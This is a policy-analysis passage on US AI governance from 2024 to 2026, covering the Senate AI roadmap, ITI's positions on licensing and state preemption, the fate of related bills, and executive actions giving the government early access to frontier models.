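The US Chamber of Commerce compared the roadmap with its own requests in more detail. Richards (2024), a policy director there, counted more than 80 recommendations and wrote that many matched what the Chamber had long wanted. The first on his list was the National AI Research Resource, which the Chamber had recommended to the Senate the previous September. Richards also welcomed the gap analysis and the money for CHIPS Act programmes, though he had some reservations about the roadmap.

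All three associations had joined ITI in asking for the research resource in 2023, so they had good reason to be pleased with that part of the roadmap. Their statements don't show what ITI thought of the rest, particularly the proposal to regulate models by their capabilities.

### Who would benefit from the money

Critics of the spending target disagreed with one another. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, worried that public money would consolidate the power of the firms that own AI's infrastructure, according to TechYes' *Senate unveils $32 billion roadmap for regulating AI*. This could happen even if every dollar went to universities, because researchers need computing power, and if the government buys it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, the grants become revenue for those companies. Students would also learn to use the companies' tools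 and might keep using them.

*Senate's AI Roadmap Released*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, questioned on free-market grounds why taxpayers should add to private spending on AI, which Goldman Sachs had projected could reach $200 billion by 2025. The magazine did approve of the senators' decision not to impose new regulations.

Supporters could answer both objections by pointing to research that companies neglect. A company has little reason to pay outsiders to find faults in its products, or to fund basic science that its competitors can use for free. The research resource would also matter most to people outside the large companies, since those companies already have plenty of computing power.

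This is a good argument for some public spending, but not for the specific figure of $32 billion. Kak's concern also depends on details the senators left open. They wanted money for the Energy Department's national laboratories, which run their own supercomputers, but did not say how much of the research resource should be publicly owned. The NSF's pilot version of the resource, which started in January 2024, relied partly on contributions from companies including Microsoft and Nvidia. These contributions gave researchers computing power sooner, but also made them partly dependent on companies whose products some of them might want to criticise.

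### The missing safeguards

Maya Wiley, the civil rights leader who had attended the first forum, thought the senators had their priorities wrong. In a statement that The Hill quoted, she welcomed the bipartisan agreement as "a beginning" but said that the focus on innovation and industry overshadowed real-world harms. Her comments to Roll Call were harsher: the roadmap, she said, "focuses almost solely on the type of investment needed to bolster Big Tech". She pointed out that people can lose homes, jobs and places in education because of AI systems that even their developers can't fully explain.

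"Almost solely" is an exaggeration, since the chapter on innovation takes up fewer than five of the sixteen pages of recommendations. Elsewhere, the senators asked committees to consider banning the use of AI for social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour, and to develop legislation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also discussed the quality of lenders' data and the protection of patients.

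But Wiley was right that the roadmap was more detailed on funding than on protections. The senators gave the Appropriations Committee a dollar figure, a list of programmes and a request for emergency money. For people harmed by automated systems, they mostly asked committees to consider whether a law was needed. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who had also briefed the senators, told Roll Call that they should have addressed AI in criminal justice and apps that track women's health. She had expected these shortcomings in a guidance document from a bipartisan group in an election year.

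Other critics thought the process had wasted time. AI Now regarded the forums as a delay. Jason Green-Lowe, who led a group concerned with catastrophic risks, complained in the Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that after a year of "listening sessions" the senators had produced a roadmap with "no destination". He had some reason to be disappointed, since Schumer had promised to do years of work in months, but eleven months later handed the subject back to committees that had been working on it throughout.

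Schumer said the group had always intended to "supplement, not supplant" the committees. The reason, FedScoop reported, was that anything Congress achieved on AI would have to be bipartisan and come from the committees. Schumer also planned to seek support from Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House. In a statement that DRG News (2024) published, he said the forums had identified policies that both parties agreed on, and he asked the committees to act "with urgency and humility".

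Some people outside industry found this reasonable. John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought the senators had balanced innovation against emerging risks and reached a genuine compromise. In *Charting a Bipartisan Course* (2024), he also said strategic investment was important to American leadership. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), the group that later worked with ITI on the AI Safety Institute, called the roadmap "an important step forward".

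A modest bill that passes can protect more people than a strict one that fails, but a list of subjects for future bills protects nobody by itself, so their defence depends on what the committees did next.

### What became of the proposals

Congress did not pass the emergency spending that the senators wanted. It largely extended the 2024 budget through 2025, then gave the NSF about $8.75 billion for 2026, slightly less than in 2024. The commission had wanted government spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion in the 2026 budget year, which ended on 30 September, but actual spending was far lower.

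The CREATE AI Act made more progress. Committees in both chambers approved it, and in September 2024 it had 67 House co-sponsors, according to a coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association. The coalition asked Congress to pass the bill alone or attach it to must-pass legislation. Congress did neither, and the bill expired when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

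House members reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in 2025. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (June 2026) lists the bill as having passed the full committee and names ITI as one of its three endorsers. The bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. In May 2025, ITI also urged the Trump administration to make long-term investments in AI research, including basic science and work on AI agents, according to ExecutiveGov's *ITI Responds to White House AI R&D Strategic Plan RFI*.

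The Future of AI Innovation Act, another bill the senators had cited, had similar trouble. It covered AI standards and research and included the prize competitions the senators wanted to fund. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in 2024, and its supporters hoped to add it to the annual defence bill. A few Republican senators resisted, including Ted Cruz, who now chairs the committee, and the AI bill was left out. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that Young and his Democratic co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, revived it in February 2026.

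The AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but did not get the permanent legal basis that ITI had requested. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill that would provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also authorise funding for the centre, though Congress would have to provide the money separately.

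These bills had industry support and had won committee votes. Their main problem was getting through the full House and Senate, which more drafting time would not have solved. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Johnson joined technology executives at the White House in late September 2026 and promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation.

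## Licensing, new regulation and a single national standard

Some companies and senators wanted much stricter regulation in 2023 than the roadmap later proposed. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024). The agency would also make companies meet safety standards and could revoke the licences of those that did not.

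Microsoft published a similar plan soon afterwards. Axios reported that Microsoft wanted a new agency to license only "highly capable" foundation models, which it expected to be few. The company admitted that such models would be hard to define. It thought the agency should judge a model by its capabilities or by the specific risks it posed to safety and security. Because capability tests needed more research, Microsoft proposed using computing power as the threshold in the meantime. Experts told Axios that this was a poor measure, since more computing power doesn't necessarily mean more risk.

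Senator Josh Hawley included licensing in his own framework for AI legislation and discussed it with Richard Blumenthal. He envisioned something close to a disclosure rule, with some safeguards a company would have to adopt to get its licence. He already worried that AI would give more power to the largest companies, and said that a system only they could comply with "would defeat the purpose". Blumenthal believed companies with fewer resources could comply but did not explain how.

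### The arguments over licensing

The case for licensing is that some dangers come from what a model can do, regardless of its intended use. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, a bank could use it to repair its systems, and a criminal could use it to break into them. The break-in is already illegal, so another rule about how people use AI would add little. A licensing agency could examine the model earlier, while one company still controls it and can restrict or withhold it.

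Smaller developers feared they could not afford to comply. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which publishes open models that anyone can download and change, told Axios he was wary of a line that let only "a handful of firms" continue cutting-edge research. Open models seemed especially vulnerable to licensing because many people develop them, and a licence probably requires one organisation to take responsibility. Some large companies objected too. Google preferred to rely on existing agencies that know particular industries, and IBM told the White House that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" for the many companies that contribute to an AI product.

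The cost to small firms depends on where Congress sets the threshold. A company that can afford to train one of the few models Microsoft had in mind can probably afford the paperwork too. But a threshold based on computing power becomes cheaper to cross every year. If Strayer was right that computing costs were falling by 70 percent a year, a training run that cost $100 million would cost less than $3 million three years later. The rule would then reach much smaller companies unless someone kept raising the threshold.

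Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to delay as well as cost. In a letter printed in the record of Strayer's September 2023 hearing, he pointed out that developers update some AI systems weekly or even daily, so a mandatory audit could be obsolete before anyone finished it. The same problem would affect licences. He also thought each official approval would give opponents of AI another chance to block it. He wanted the government to exhaust existing remedies, such as product recalls, before it considered "burdensome licensing mandates".

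Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings article, chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017. In his experience, licences protected their holders from competition, while the industry gradually weakened the public duties that came with them. He also doubted that an agency could enforce AI licences. The FCC once shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and Wheeler expected free open models to make "pirate AI" just as easy to set up.

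This last objection is weaker than it looks. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it, which is a reason to examine the most capable ones first. A licence would also gain some time if the free models were less capable than the restricted ones, though it could not bind developers in other countries.

Wheeler still thought Altman was two-thirds right. He wanted a new federal agency and binding standards, but he thought the standards should apply to everyone who offers AI and be based on its effects. He compared this with the FCC's treatment of Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The FCC limited the signal but did not tell the manufacturer how to design the toy. Wheeler's position is useful for judging ITI's because it shows that someone can oppose licensing and still want strict new law.

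### What ITI said about it

Oxman did not use the word "licensing" in his forum statement. Strayer did not use it in his written testimony or aloud at his hearing, and the senators who questioned him did not raise it.

In his spoken answers, Strayer discussed regulation more generally. Senator John Hickenlooper, who chaired the hearing, asked how the government could hold malicious users of AI accountable. Strayer replied that this was a job for law enforcement and existing law. For everyone else, he wanted the heaviest duties on the highest-risk uses and lighter ones on uses like predictive text in an email. He said small businesses, and people experimenting without commercial plans, might face a lower standard than companies making "massive commercial deployments". That would address part of the small developers' objection to licensing, although he did not mention the objection himself.

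Senator Ted Cruz came closest to getting an answer on licensing. In a written question after the hearing, he called "licensing regimes", a new regulatory agency and mandatory impact assessments extremely onerous, and asked how small businesses felt about the push for regulation. Strayer did not mention licensing in his reply, but said that "haphazard or overly broad" rules would hurt companies of all sizes, especially small ones.

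The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union both wanted the AI Act to put high-risk duties on foundation models themselves. Strayer wrote that a foundation model should face the act's requirements only when someone builds it into a high-risk use. In reply to Hickenlooper, he also wrote that several federal agencies already had enough authority to carry out AI policy.

These answers suggest that ITI would have opposed the plans of Altman and Microsoft, though neither Oxman nor Strayer said so. Both plans called for a new agency and would have required developers to get permission before anyone had chosen a use for their models. ITI may have had a practical reason to avoid the subject. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft called for licensing while Google wanted to leave AI to existing agencies, and all three companies are ITI members today.

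### Dangers that come before any use

The model that finds flaws in software is a difficult case for ITI. If thieves copied it from the lab that built it, no deployer would have any duties, because no hospital or bank has deployed it. Oxman expected the developer to manage faults in the model, but this model has no fault, because the lab trained it to find flaws. Under a purely use-based law, the lab might have no duty to test for this danger or to guard against theft.

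ITI partly addresses this in its AI Accountability Framework, a list of seven "baseline" practices for developers and deployers. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the practices include testing frontier models for vulnerabilities before release and assessing risks from early in a model's development. ITI vice president Courtney Lang called the framework a guide that policymakers could build on. ITI therefore accepts that developers should look for dangers before anyone has decided how a model will be used.

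But when the practice is voluntary, a developer whose model does badly on a test decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to release, perhaps while a competitor is about to release a similar one.

Mike Flynn, the ITI senior vice president, returned to the subject in his June 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. He told senators that the latest models could find and fix software flaws "at an extraordinary scale and speed". He asked Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, a permanent legal basis and more money, partly because it assesses what frontier models can do. He also warned that regulating models would have "ripple effects", changing how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan data centres, and so affecting the market for chips. These effects are a good reason to draft such a regulation carefully,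 but almost any important rule for a large industry has similar ones.

By 2026, ITI supported testing of a model's capabilities by both companies and the government. It had not said that the government should be able to block a release because of the results, which is the main power that licensing would add.

### From existing law to a national standard

ITI was much more open about preemption. Strayer's 2023 testimony endorsed a federal privacy law that would override state privacy laws, a position ITI had also taken before a House committee in 2022. He did not ask for a federal law that would override state AI laws.

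The question came up in June 2025, when Cruz added an AI provision to the Senate's budget bill. It offered states a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure if they paused much of their regulation of AI. Cruz's Senate Commerce Committee published supportive quotations in *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. The Consumer Technology Association and the US Chamber of Commerce explicitly backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, and the National Retail Federation backed a temporary one.

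ITI explicitly supported the $500 million infrastructure programme and said that Congress should provide "a predictable national framework". It also urged senators to prioritise "the AI provision", which included the moratorium. ITI therefore endorsed the provision as a whole, but did not mention the moratorium or explicitly endorse it in the quoted statement. The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

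That September, Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI developers apply for relief from federal rules that hold back new products, with safeguards against fraud and risks to health and public safety. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, ITI welcomed the bill's introduction and thanked Cruz for promoting "regulatory flexibility". Other supporters hoped the bill would help prevent a patchwork of state laws, but ITI did not mention the states.

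Waiving rules for AI companies is in tension with ITI's 2023 argument that existing law could deal with many of AI's harms, because that law protects fewer people if agencies suspend parts of it. ITI could reply that supervised waivers are a sensible way to find out which old rules no longer make sense. Whether that is true depends on how strictly officials apply the safeguards.

In October 2025, ITI asked the White House science office for a unified federal framework (Smith, 2025, *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation*). The next month, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 10 December, a day before Trump signed an executive order on the subject, Oxman urged him and Congress to establish "a clear, preemptive national framework" so that businesses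 would not face "fifty different regulatory regimes" (MLex, 2025, *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'*).

Oxman's request follows from one of ITI's concerns in 2023, when he and Strayer both warned about conflicting layers of regulation. Fifty states can produce more of these conflicts than a few federal agencies can.

A single national standard is harder to reconcile with ITI's test for new law. Strayer had accepted new AI legislation only for a specific harm that existing law did not adequately cover. Having many state regimes burdens companies, but that is not a harm the law has failed to cover. State laws are also existing law. Suppose a state required the makers of hiring software to publish evidence that their scores predict job performance. In a gap analysis, that requirement would count as protection for applicants whom Title VII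 does not help. Congress would reopen the gap if it preempted the state's law without replacing it. Oxman could answer that a national framework would contain its own protections, but its value would then depend on what they are.

In March 2026 the White House proposed terms for a single national standard. According to the National Governors Association's summary, *The White House National Legislative Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, states would keep their general laws on fraud, child protection and consumer protection. They would lose the power to regulate the development of AI, or to penalise developers when other people use their models unlawfully. If Congress agreed to these terms without passing safety rules of its own, no state could require a lab to test a model that finds software flaws, and federal law would not require it either.

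An article in Fortune (2026) disputed the need for preemption, arguing that the fear of a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality" because a few state laws increasingly work as national standards. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose safety information and report incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. A large developer that sells in California has to comply, wherever it is based. The argument is reasonable for frontier models, which few companies build, but less convincing for a small company that sells hiring or lending software in many states.

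Two members of the House offered a compromise on 4 June 2026, a bipartisan draft bill announced in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the bill would set up a national framework under which frontier developers would have to report to the government and pay for outside audits, and would face possible fines if they didn't comply. BSA, the business software association, called the draft "credible and substantive".

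ITI does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft. A week after its release, Flynn endorsed more than a dozen bills by name in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, on subjects from export licensing to liquid cooling, but he mentioned neither the draft nor preemption. That committee has no obvious role in preempting state AI laws, so the omission may mean little. Still, the draft gave ITI a good opportunity to show which duties it would accept in exchange for a single standard. In 2023 Paul Barrett of New York University told Axios he worried that technology companies would welcome regulation in general and then find fault with every actual bill.

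Supporters of preemption had not won by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that technology companies had lost the fight in the Senate and in Connecticut. Congress was considering a federal floor, which would set minimum rules and let states go further. That would not give Oxman what he asked for, because companies could still face different additional rules in each of the fifty states.

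### Early access to models and the charge of licensing

While Congress argued, Trump dealt with frontier models by executive order. He signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reported that he signed it in private, nearly two weeks after postponing the signing of an earlier version because he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

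Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. Under a final clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

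The test applies to a model's capabilities, whatever people use the model for. In 2023 ITI objected to mandatory European rules with a similar trigger. Flynn nonetheless called the order "a constructive, pro-innovation step" on 11 June and praised it as a framework for collaboration. The simplest explanation is that ITI objects much less to capability tests when they are voluntary.

Commentators disagreed about how voluntary the system would be. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* described the government test as the "scaffolding" for a mandatory system and urged the administration to go further. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute approved of the licensing clause but was uneasy about officials helping to choose trusted partners. Just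 Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have required licences anyway without support from an existing or new statute.

The day after Flynn testified, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, which was still an ITI member. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using the company's new Claude Fable 5 model. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models and could not restore them until 1 July. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the department apparently acted because Amazon, another ITI member, had reported a way around the model's safeguards. Transformer called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because officials had acted after the model's release and without an agreed threshold.

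The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, but an essay in the Harvard Law Review suggested that these rules are a poor fit for a publicly available model. A Biden-era rule would have added model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

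OpenAI faced similar pressure two weeks later. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, as Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework voluntary "in name only". In October an article on the legal site Lawfare also called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and discussed the many questions the arrangement left open.

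The critics are largely right that the system works like licensing in practice, although the order does not create a licence and no law makes a company get permission in advance. The action against Anthropic came after release, and OpenAI agreed to its restrictions. But a developer that has watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market can't easily refuse a request to delay its own.

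ITI does not appear to have said publicly whether it agrees with them. The events went against much of what it had asked for. At his 2023 hearing, Strayer wanted the government to consult companies closely on export controls and aim the controls at military uses. Flynn told senators that companies need "clarity and certainty", and urged Congress to leave the details of export controls to the Commerce Department's export bureau and to increase the bureau's budget by 90 percent. One day later, the department used those controls to shut down an ITI member's product. A licensing law would in theory have been more burdensome, but it could have given Anthropic published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a clear right to appeal.
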